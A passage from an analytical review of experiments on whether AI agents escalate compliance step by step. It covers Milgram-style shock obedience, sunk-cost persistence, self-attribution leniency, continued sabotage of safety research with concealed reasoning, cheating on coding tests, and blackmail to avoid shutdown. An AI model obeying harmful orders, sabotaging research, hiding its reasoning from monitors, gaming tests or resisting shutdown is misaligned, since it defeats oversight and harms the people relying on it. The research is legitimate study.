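| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models gave the final shock in 800 runs, or 30%, and three models accounted for 615 of those. The other eight gave it in fewer than 10% of their runs. The abstract's statement that "most models reached or approached the final shock level before refusing" is therefore misleading about what usually happened. It is true of each model's most obedient run, since every model except Kimi-K2.5 gave the final shock at least once in 240 runs.

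In the condition closest to Milgram's, which kept comments and had no threats or forced presses, models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs. The same three models accounted for all but two of these. The typical model was much less obedient. DeepSeek-V3 was the median of the 11 models when ranked by the average of the highest button they pressed. Its average was 7.4, so on average it stopped before the learner begged to be let out.

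#### What deleting the comments did

The most striking result came from DeepSeek-V3, which gave the final shock in 18 of 30 runs when the program deleted its comments and in none when the program kept them. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the runs where the model refused, its first refusal came on average at about button 8 with its comments and after button 10 without them. Across all the models and conditions, deleting comments raised the share of runs that ended in the final shock from 25% to 36%.

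The effect varied by model. Without threats or forced presses, deletion added 40 final shocks across the 11 models, 33 of them from DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3n. GPT-OSS-20B gave the same number with or without deletion. Several other models almost never reached the last button in either condition, so final shocks could not be used to tell whether deletion affected them. Their average highest button did usually rise with deletion.

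The required format put the choice before the comment, so a comment could influence only later choices, and only if it stayed in the context. This is good evidence that an agent's record affects how far it goes, and it fits the two-agent example. A comment expressing worry about the learner is evidence of a cautious agent, and deleting it leaves only compliant actions that could have come from an agent with no doubts.

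Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the model's tendency to continue a repeated string of tokens overrides its understanding of what the string means. Deleting the comments would encourage this too, because it makes the repetition more regular. Replacing the comments with irrelevant text of the same length could help to distinguish the two explanations. If irrelevant text protected the model as well as the doubts in its comments did, the regular pattern would be the more likely cause. If it gave no protection, the meaning of the comments must matter.

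A supporter of the parahuman view could also explain the result, since a person who reread their own objections before each shock might find it harder to go on. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who shortens an agent's context should be wary of removing the agent's doubts while keeping its actions.

#### What the forced presses did

The forced presses work as a kind of continuation test. They look like the best way to test whether earlier compliance causes later compliance, since the researchers inserted the earlier compliance themselves. Final shocks rose from 341 in 1,320 runs (26%) without forced presses to 459 in 1,320 (35%) with them.

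But the program also took half of the decisions away from the model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of ending the run at each button, whatever is in its record. With 12 decisions it reaches the end in

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

or 28% of runs. With only the six even-numbered buttons left to decide, the figure is

$$0.9^{6} \approx 0.53$$

or 53%. The forced presses nearly double the rate in this example, although the record has no influence on the model at all.

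The published counts allow an estimate of how much of the real increase arose in this way. If a model finishes a share $p$ of its runs with 12 decisions, and it is equally likely to stop at odd and even buttons, it should finish a share $\sqrt{p}$ with six. Applying this to each model in each pair of matching conditions predicts about 434 final shocks with forced presses. The actual number rose from 341 to 459, so the missing chances to refuse are enough to explain most of the increase.

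The remainder appears only where the program kept the comments. The models gave 204 final shocks there, compared with about 172 predicted by the calculation. Where the program deleted the comments, they gave 255, close to the predicted 262 or so. A forced press came with no comment, so it also left fewer doubts in the record, which may be why it mattered only when the comments were kept. This is a rough estimate from small groups, and it could easily change if refusals clustered on particular buttons.

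#### Refusals that did not count

Some of the compliance in the table may come from the software, which discarded any reply that contained no recognisable choice and asked again, up to ten times. Between 32% and 62% of the replies from the two GPT-OSS models were invalid for this reason, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy believe that most of these were refusals, but they have not confirmed it.

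Suppose a model complies in 40% of its replies and refuses in 60%, but five out of six refusals are invalid. The program discards the invalid replies, which are half of the total. Four in five of the remaining replies are compliant, so a model that usually refuses appears to comply 80% of the time. This effect may partly explain why GPT-OSS-20B is one of the three models that gave most of the final shocks. The same could happen in a real system that automatically retries whenever an agent's reply doesn't fit the expected format.

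The shutdown threat made little difference overall, with 406 final shocks in the runs that included it and 394 in those that did not. Many runs never reached the threat, because the experimenter used it only after a fifth refusal.

#### The missing first request for the last button

No condition began with the twelfth button, which gave the largest shock, so the experiment can't show that giving smaller shocks first made the models more willing to give the largest one, as Gilbert claimed for people. LFM2-24B gave the largest shock in 230 of 240 runs, but it may be so obedient that it would have done so without the earlier steps. Kimi-K2.5 pressed many of the lower buttons but never the last, so for that model a long record of compliance was not enough.

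Pihlakas and Dagohoy acknowledge that they have not established that gradual steps cause compliance, and they propose a further condition in which the model can't see its earlier actions. If gradual steps increase compliance because the model sees what it has already done, compliance should fall in this condition. The learner's earlier reactions would have to stay in the context, since otherwise the model would also lose its evidence that the shocks hurt. Even then, the comparison would be most informative for models like DeepSeek-V3, which sometimes stop and sometimes go on, because seeing earlier actions can't change the behavior of a model that always presses the button or never does.

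## The view that the comparison misleads

On both the parahuman view and the context view, an agent's earlier steps should influence its later ones, though for different reasons. A third view is that experiments on people are a poor guide to how agents behave. Models given the classic tasks often don't show the human pattern, and a technique that sways people can have opposite effects on two models. When a model does behave like the people in a famous experiment, it may be imitating descriptions of them in its training data.

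### Staw's task without the escalation

Barkett and colleagues ran Staw's investment task on o4-mini 2,000 times, 500 in each of the four conditions. These are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that it gave to the division that had received the first investment:

| | Good news about that division | Bad news about that division |
|---|---|---|
| Model made the first choice | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
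| Predecessor made the first choice | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

Staw's participants gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. o4-mini gave the least in that condition, and never more than $8 million in any of those 500 runs. But responsibility may not explain the small gap between the two amounts in the last column. Only the responsible version included a warning that the model's job depended on sound judgment, and such a warning could make a model quicker to cut its losses.

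The larger difficulty is deciding which people to compare o4-mini with. The Polish participants in Białek and colleagues' study also favoured the successful division, regardless of who had chosen it. o4-mini therefore behaved quite like this larger and more recent group, though unlike Staw's students. The experiment is better evidence that models don't reproduce a famous result than that models differ from people.

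In a second experiment, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. After bad news, it never once in 500 runs supported a plan to reinvest in the failing division. Barkett and colleagues take this as a sign of rational cost-benefit logic. But by their figures, it supported only 12.6% of plans to move the money elsewhere. After good news, it supported 85.8% of plans to leave the recovering division and 5.6% of plans to stay. No sensible adviser would do that, so either the advice or the scoring is faulty.

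### Two conditions that did produce escalation

o4-mini did escalate when it worked in pairs. Two agents responsible for a failing investment exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. If one of them made the decision and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2% of 249 runs. If they decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of 251.

The paper's figures for the money are inconsistent. It gives the consumer division's average share as 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, which are the same numbers as the escalation rates. Given the group sizes, those averages would produce an overall average of 0.728, but the paper gives 0.487. The escalation counts reproduce the result of the paper's significance test, so the mistake is probably confined to the column of averages. Still, without the correct averages it is hard to say how much money the pairs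 put into failing divisions.

The experiment also did not test a single agent that deliberated for three rounds, so the effect could come from the extra discussion. Or agents of equal standing may settle on whatever the first one proposes because each tends to agree with the other. That would be a problem for anyone who uses several agents to check one another, but it has little to do with self-justification.

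The other condition cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades. The division was in decline, and the executive's stock options depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. Over 2,000 runs, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

Barkett and colleagues compared the declining division's share with an even split rather than with a matched control, which would keep the divisions' results the same and either remove the personal story or tie the executive's fortune to the healthier division. Because of the stock options, putting money into the declining division might also have served the executive's own interests, which could explain the choice without past commitment. The number of runs is also misleading, because many runs gave identical answers. The published quartiles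 imply that at least a quarter of the runs gave the division exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter exactly 83.60%. The average is about what it would be if nearly every run had given one of those two answers.

So o4-mini can write the decision of a desperate executive when the prompt describes one. That is a reason to be careful with personas, but it doesn't show that the model escalates when it hasn't been given one.

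### Newer measurements of sunk cost

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model decided whether to continue business projects, and only some prompts included a sentence about earlier spending. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the scenario was a textbook one or newly invented, and which personality, if any, the prompt gave the model. In nine of the 12 combinations the earlier spending made no difference, and in the other three the difference was under two percentage points. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 points.

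However, the scenarios made the right answer easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A weak pull towards continuing would not show up if the model was nowhere near choosing to continue.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of such a pull in another model, Jev, which assigns a probability to each answer on a fixed list rather than writing text. Jev answered a sunk-cost question from Arkes and Blumer and a reworded version, and rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses. But on the original question, earlier spending raised the average probability of investing from 1.0% to 7.1% with the answers in one order and to 5.9% in the other. On the reworded question, it rose from zero to about 9%.

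A test that recorded only Jev's chosen answers would have found no effect. The rise in the chance of investing from 1.0% to 7.1% multiplies the odds by about 7.6. If earlier spending multiplied the odds by the same factor in a closer decision, it would raise a 30% chance of investing to about 76%. A null result on an easy question is therefore weak evidence about a hard one, though the experiment doesn't show that the effect would be proportionally the same.

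Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a task closer to the work agents do. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents, with a limit of 12 tool calls. In the test runs, the agent's context already contained ten searches along a path that could not lead to the answer. In the comparison runs, the ten searches had the same format and nearly the same length but turned up only neutral documents. The researchers recorded whether the agent ever switched to the path that did lead to the answer.

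Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end. Qwen3-Next's rate fell from 87% to 23.5%. The other seven models' rates fell by 3.6 to 17.4 points but stayed above 80%. The two histories were so similar in length that length can't explain the drop.

But in a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. If anything, Qwen3-Next switched somewhat less after another assistant's work. The agents persisted, as people do, but they did not show the sensitivity to responsibility that made Staw's experiment famous. This result fits the context view better than the parahuman one.

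Even the persistence may have another explanation, because the prompt ended by telling the agent to continue "from where you left off". After ten searches along a dead end, an obedient agent might take that as an instruction to stay on it. In an exploratory version, the agents did their own searching and the early results steered them towards the dead end. Many runs ended before the steering stopped, but among the rest, switching was generally common.

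Results from a game about filling fishing nets are harder to reconcile with the claim that models lack the human tendency. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game from an experiment on people. A player fills each net with one kind of animal and on every turn receives new offers of crabs, octopuses and fish. Switching to another animal empties the net, but a sudden improvement in the offers can make switching worthwhile. The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay, a score that would be zero for an ideal player.

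People scored 3.2 on average, which means they persisted too long. The score was 2.7 for Qwen3 32B, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no score because it almost never switched. It switched once in each of ten runs and never in the other 30. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, scored −1.7, which means it gave up too early. It also often produced invalid answers, which may partly explain its score.

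Several models therefore persist too long, some of them more than people, but they share no common pattern that was predictable from the human result. Models and people with similar scores can also play differently. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people but chose worse alternatives when it switched, and it filled fewer nets.

The differences may not last. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers on preference tasks, while the advanced ones are often rational on belief tasks. Deciding whether to abandon a project involves both preferences and beliefs, so it is not obvious whether more advanced models would decide more like people or more rationally.

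### One technique with opposite effects

Even when a technique clearly influences models, the direction can depend on the model. In Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, a typical small request was to name the advertising agency most complacent about its known problems. The larger request was to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. These are the shares of small requests that each model granted, over 60 such questions:

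| Model | Cold | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

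The larger request more than doubled Opus 5's compliance and almost eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although the two models had started at similar rates. The changes were statistically significant for every model except GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Model size doesn't explain why the effects differed, since the technique lowered compliance in the strongest OpenAI and Google models tested but raised it in Anthropic's strongest.

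Some of Opus 5's increase may not be a reaction to refusing, because it cleanly refused the larger request only 57.5% of the time. It granted the small request in 42.3% of runs after a clean refusal, and in at least 97% of runs where it had already given some or all of the ranking. The latter runs look more like stepwise compliance than its reverse. However, refusals were more common on some questions than others, and an analysis that accounts for this by comparing each question with itself still finds a rise of 27 to 34 points after a clean refusal.

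The result for the harmless question is a bigger problem for the comparison with people. Freedman and Fraser's housewives became more willing to help after answering a few questions about soap, but all nine models became less willing after answering the harmless question, seven of them significantly so. So there is no simple rule that complying once makes a model more likely to comply again.

It doesn't rule out the context view, because an assistant that has just given a neutral, factual answer may seem less likely to follow it with a harsh opinion. The content of the earlier request seems to matter a great deal. Meincke and colleagues' easier related request doubled the share of requests that the same version of GPT-5 mini did not refuse, from 32.7% to 65.8%.

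Jordan also tried the technique on requests that the models had sometimes refused in public safety tests. No model's compliance rose significantly, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions required only an opinion. A forged receipt is also usable, so the large increases in the table are weak evidence of whether an agent would produce one.

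Defenders of the comparison can point to the one part of the human effect that appeared in every model. Each model was more willing to comply after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Techniques used on people can also backfire, as Chartrand and colleagues found. But human experiments usually average over many people, whereas a firm may run thousands of sessions on a single model. If the firm switches suppliers, the same sequence of requests could start to have the opposite effect.

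### Playing the part of a subject

Models are trained on descriptions of the experiments that researchers now run on them. Bose used Solomon Asch's conformity study to test how much this matters. In Asch's study, people judged the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a third of the time.

When the prompt described an ordinary group task, gpt-oss-120B never gave the group's wrong answer in 120 trials. It did so in 83.3% of trials when the task was presented as a replication of Asch's experiment. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway. Replacing the lines with invented strings of symbols reduced the rate of conformity to 39.2%. Two Llama models ignored the group almost every time, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

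gpt-oss-120B seems to have supplied the result for which the experiment is known. Bose points out that the name could also have worked as an instruction, since a prompt that mentions conformity may be read as a request to conform. Nor does a model act out every famous finding on cue, because naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect.

This kind of copying may also be shallow. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that 37.5% of responses from ChatGPT and Qwen followed a human preference when doing so cost nothing, although the models had no stake in it. That share fell as the cost rose.

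Milgram's experiment is at least as famous as Asch's. The agents that gave 450 volts in Ben-Zion and colleagues' study may have recognised the experiment and treated the screams as fiction. A fair test would compare the original with a disguised version. For example, an agent that controls a building's heating could receive orders to lower the temperature in one flat one degree at a time, while the tenant's messages grow more desperate.

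Recognition is especially troublesome for measuring stepwise compliance, because a long series of shocks is easier to recognise than a single request. Suppose a model gives the maximum shock 60% of the time if it recognises the experiment and 20% if it does not. It recognises a cold request for that shock in a quarter of runs, and the same request after 11 smaller shocks in three-quarters. Its compliance will then be

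$$0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.30$$

for the cold request and

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

after the series. That looks like a 20-point effect of earlier compliance, but the model has only become surer that it is in an experiment.

The error could also go the other way. Bose cites work by Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models refused more often when they took a prompt for an audit and complied more often when they took it for a hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often on prompts they recognised as unreal. Researchers who don't measure recognition can't tell which of these is happening. Some models can't be tested with fabricated tool histories at all. Xiao and Yu had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of their sunk-cost test because its safety layer blocks them.

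People, like AI agents, can doubt that the harm in an experiment is real. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, notes that Orne and Holland argued in 1968 that Milgram's laboratory gave people reason to think the shocks were not real. If many of them did think so, agents that doubt the harm are in much the same position as the original volunteers, and both experiments are weaker evidence about what happens when the harm is real.

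Robbins's main argument is about what counts as obedience. In Kaposi and Sumeghy's recordings, the people who went to 450 volts gave the shocks the experimenter seemed to want but often broke his written procedure. Robbins asks whether they were aligned with the experimenter or with the experiment.

With agents too, counting final shocks doesn't distinguish one that follows its written instructions from one that follows whatever the user seems to want now. Robbins compares the printed procedure to the early text in a model's context, which stays there but loses its influence as each breach passes without comment. Robbins offers no experiment to support this analogy. The essay also describes AI systems as never pushing back, which is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.8 refusing almost every cold request in Jordan's study.

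The role-play objection is strongest against claims about motive. If a model is only reciting the lines of the teacher in Milgram's experiment, its compliance is weak evidence about whether it has any urge to obey. But an agent in ordinary use also has to act without being sure that what it reads is real, because the ledger, the employee and the missing receipt all reach it as text, just as they would in a test. If it complies more readily when it suspects an exercise, the danger is that it will mistake a real ledger for a fictional one and forge the receipt.

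A tendency also does not have to be human to matter. Qwen3-Next kept pursuing the dead end in about three runs out of four, which would have been a problem for anyone relying on it for the answer, whether or not people make the same mistake for the same reason.

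## Which mechanisms can apply to agents and which need a human mind

The three views lead to different predictions for cases where someone else took the earlier actions. If an agent is defending its own record, it should be free to change course when it inherits a colleague's. If it is only extending the text in its context, who wrote that text should matter little. If the comparison with people is misleading, the effect of inheriting a record could differ from model to model.

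### When the earlier action was the agent's own

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models, all now old, for 30 biases. For escalation of commitment, they described a past business decision and some evidence that it had been a mistake, then asked how strongly the model intended to change it. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to someone else. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. GPT-4o averaged 0.12, roughly equivalent to answering 44% for its own decision and 50% for someone else's. This difference is in the direction Staw found, but it is small, and GPT-4o had not made the decision, only been told in the prompt that it had.

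In a later study, models made the first choice themselves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. A second prompt showed Gemma either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also described a fictional second model and, in most cases, gave that model's answer. Gemma then answered again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. When the other model disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

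Some of the switching was probably random. A model that picks one option 80% of the time will contradict itself on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions if it answers twice independently, and seeing the first answer could prevent this. But the probability Gemma assigned to its first answer also rose by about 0.21 when that answer was visible, even though it held no new information about the city. On a very easy task, Gemma changed the answer it was shown 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct one in place, so it was not just copying.

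When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer was another model's, seeing that answer no longer made Gemma less likely to switch. It switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A rational respondent would instead give more weight to the other model's answer than to its own, because its own first answer tells it nothing new, whereas an independent model's answer is new evidence.

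This is good evidence that ownership can matter, at least in a small model answering trivia. The cause is less clearly similar to self-justification. People defending a choice should play down criticism of it, but Gemma gave opposing advice two to two and a half times the weight that probability theory would justify. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. That explanation doesn't require the model to have any desire to be right.

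Models also judge their own earlier actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and then rate them, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one where the user supplied the patch. In fresh conversations, models rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a patch it had written in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The extra leniency went mostly to patches that failed. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it read about the leak in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

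In Ben-Zion and colleagues' study, every agent that rated the shocks had taken part in giving them, so there were no moral ratings from uninvolved agents for comparison. Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action, so differences between actions can't explain the leniency. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

Telling a model that it had written the patch hardly changed its ratings. Models became more lenient only when the patch appeared in their own turn, and this effect was weaker and often absent if another model had written the patch and the researchers had inserted it. Models therefore seem to recognise their own work in some way, rather than simply trusting anything in their own turns.

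That may explain why Xiao and Yu found that agents kept pursuing a dead end about as often whether the earlier searches were presented as their own or as another assistant's. The researchers had fabricated all the searches, so the agents had no work of their own to favour. If this is right, many experiments with invented histories will underestimate the effect of ownership. An agent that sees less risk in a backdated invoice may also be readier to backdate another, but Khullar and colleagues measured ratings in short exchanges and did not test whether leniency leads to further misconduct.

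### Wrongdoing already under way

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes a continuation test with 297 scenarios in which the model works as a research agent inside an AI company. When the agents received only a research task, none of them sabotaged it. In the other part of the study, a separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and the tested model took over partway through. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

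The rise from zero to 7% looks like an effect of the invented record, but that record also supplied a motive and a half-finished plan, which a model might read as a description of its job. The low rates matter more for the dispute between the views, because a model that mostly extended whatever pattern it found would have continued the sabotage far more than 7% of the time. The rates also differ among models from a single company, which suggests that training can greatly weaken the tendency.

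In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview did continue after a history that contained reasoning about sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage privately while presenting its work as benign. The rate was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI does not know why the rates differ.

All these models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and some may also notice that they didn't write the history. In a similar test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of the misaligned histories. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no examples of the model's own misconduct to test whether it would deny those too. On ordinary coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say they had written successful runs than failed ones. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful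 runs. A model that denies writing something may therefore sometimes be judging the quality of the work rather than who wrote it.

Models can also abandon a position inserted into their history without noting the insertion. The researchers found questions on which a model consistently preferred one option, such as independent video games over blockbusters, and inserted an earlier answer favouring the other. When they asked for a final choice, Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference while accepting the earlier answer as its own. Across models, recognising a forged answer was almost uncorrelated with departing from it.

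A model's settled preferences may therefore keep it from continuing a bad record, especially when the record is very unlike what it would have done itself. This makes continuation tests an uncertain guide to stepwise compliance. An agent that gradually comes to forge a receipt has taken each earlier step itself, and willingly, whereas a history of flagrant sabotage written by another model consists of steps the agent didn't take and probably would have refused.

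### A drive to finish

People sometimes persist because they are close to the end and want the job done. Agents may learn a similar tendency from training. Training that rewards a model whenever its code passes the tests will strengthen any behavior that makes them pass, including undetected cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests for this with coding tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass. Leading models of the time often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. The problem persists. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

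None of this requires past investment, and an agent that cheats at the first attempt has not escalated anything. Even if cheating becomes more common after many failed attempts, commitment need not be the reason. Suppose an agent starts out 80% sure that a task is solvable, each honest attempt at a solvable task works half the time, and the agent cheats once it thinks the next honest attempt has less than a 10% chance. After $n$ failures, that chance is

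$$0.5 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.5^n}{0.8 \times 0.5^n + 0.2}$$

which is 40% at the start, 10% after four failures and under 6% after five. The agent works honestly five times and then cheats. From outside this looks like growing desperation, but the agent was willing to cheat all along and has merely learned that honesty won't work.

Something like desperation may nevertheless exist inside models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts such as fear or joy. According to *Desperation in LLMs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026), the same study found that the pattern for desperation can trigger cheating on coding tests and blackmail to avoid being shut down. Sawtell-Rickson also describes coding agents that seemed to become desperate after repeated failures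 and continued pressure, though this is one user's impression.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an explanation close to the parahuman view. Training pushes a model to act like a character with human traits, so it may be natural for the model to develop mechanisms that emulate parts of human psychology. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether we can learn about the brain from these mechanisms.

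The finding matters for the comparison with people because it concerns a cause, not just a resemblance in behaviour. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a pattern inside an agent and see what changes, but they can't do this as cleanly with a person's desperation. However, desperation is a response to present pressure. To connect it with escalation, researchers would have to show that the pattern grows stronger as an agent invests more in a failing task, and that suppressing it makes the agent more likely to stop.

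### Other agents' conduct as precedent

When someone in an organisation breaks a rule and goes unpunished, others can treat it as a precedent. Agents also respond to bad examples, though in Ozer and colleagues' experiment a teammate's admission of cheating raised the cheating rate by only 3.3 percentage points. Research on larger teams suggests that splitting up a job may do more harm than bad examples.

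Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at respecting ethical standards. In the transcripts, agents worked on narrow parts of a problem and overlooked the constraints on the whole. Agents that were behaving well also failed to correct those that weren't. Failing to correct another agent's breach is different from copying it, but it leaves the breach in place as an example.

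Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, a manager agent divided the work of writing a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents were instructed to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for at most 14 patients. Because 28 had sepsis, the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

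The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of Mythos Preview agents wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for the two other models. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover it, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else or explain it away.

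In an analysis that pooled the models, single agents caught 24.1 points more of the cases than teams did. The gap shrank to 3.9 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours therefore explain

$$\frac{24.1 - 3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

of the gap in a statistical sense. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, though, so something else that made a run careless could have lowered both the testing and the score. The pattern was also less clear in a second task, a program that recommended news articles. There the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model instead of the largest.

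Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, helped more, and combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy. These changes could help even if the agents had never felt less responsible, because each had kept to its assigned part, as agents usually should, and none had been assigned the whole program. The pharmacy company's data-entry staff were in a similar position.

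### The mechanisms one by one

For each mechanism in the table, a model could have a counterpart that produces similar behaviour without the human feeling or motive. The last column is about that counterpart, because a model can act embarrassed whether or not it can feel embarrassment.

| Mechanism | What it needs in a person | Possible counterpart in a model | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
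| Self-justification | A wish to have been right | Leniency towards the model's own turns | Good for ratings, mixed for actions |
| Loss aversion | Losses that hurt more than equal gains please | Cautious choices learned from human writing | Weak |
| Drive to finish | Wanting the job done | A habit strengthened by rewards for completed tasks | Good for cheating, unclear for escalation |
| Consistency | Remembering an earlier act and wanting to match it | Predicting the next act from the record | Fairly good, but the direction varies |
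| Shifting standard | Judging each case by the last one | Recent examples that outweigh an earlier rule | Indirect |
| Missing breakpoint | No obvious place to object | A request that closely resembles one already granted | Indirect |
| Deference to authority | Accepting someone's right to give orders | Training to follow instructions | Good for obedience, weaker for authority |
| Shifted responsibility | Believing that others will deal with the problem | Keeping to an assigned part of the work | Good on one task |
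| Embarrassment | Dread of an awkward scene | Training to be agreeable | Indirect |
| Dulled feeling | Discomfort that fades with repetition | An internal signal that weakens with repetition | Indirect |
| Teaching newcomers | Veterans who reward and shame recruits | Notes and records that new agents read | Some |

Handing the next decision to a newcomer is the natural test for self-justification, but it needs care with a language model. A fresh copy that receives exactly the same context is in the same position as the original. The experimenter therefore has to vary how the copy receives the record. Take a session in which the bookkeeping agent has already backdated the dinner, and branch it three ways before the request for the receipt. One copy finds the earlier changes in its own turns. Another reads about them in a log left by a different agent. The last gets the altered ledger and the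 facts about the dinner, but no record of who granted what. If $p_{\text{own}}$, $p_{\text{log}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ are the rates at which they forge the receipt, then

$$p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{log}}) + (p_{\text{log}} - p_{\text{none}})$$

where the first bracket is the effect of ownership and the second is the effect of the record. Suppose the rates are 40%, 35% and 10%. Replacing the agent but passing on its log would then remove only five of the 30 points, and the firm would do better to withhold the log. If the rates were 40%, 12% and 10%, replacing the agent would remove nearly all of the effect. The agent should have made the earlier changes itself, since inserting them would probably weaken any effect of ownership.

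Malberg and colleagues report an average loss aversion score of 0.33 across their 20 models, on a scale from −1 to 1, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. They offered a choice between a certain gain of $a$ and an even chance of winning $\lambda a$ or losing $a$, with $\lambda$ greater than 2. The gamble's average payoff is $(\lambda - 1)a/2$, which exceeds the certain gain only if $\lambda$ is greater than 3. If $\lambda$ is between 2 and 3, a model that maximised its expected winnings would score as loss averse. A cleaner test would keep the outcomes fixed and change only the description. For example, an agent with 40 searches left could be told either that it has lost 60 of its 100 searches or that it has 40 to use, and then choose between a safe plan and a risky one.

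Researchers could test whether a drive to finish causes escalation by varying progress and resources used separately, as Conlon and Garland did with people. For instance, an agent might have used 50 searches when it receives bad news, and be either a fifth or nine-tenths of the way through its task. If only progress affects whether it continues, the escalation is not a sunk cost effect. A developer could also run the test on one model before and after the training that rewards completed tasks, to see whether that training is responsible.

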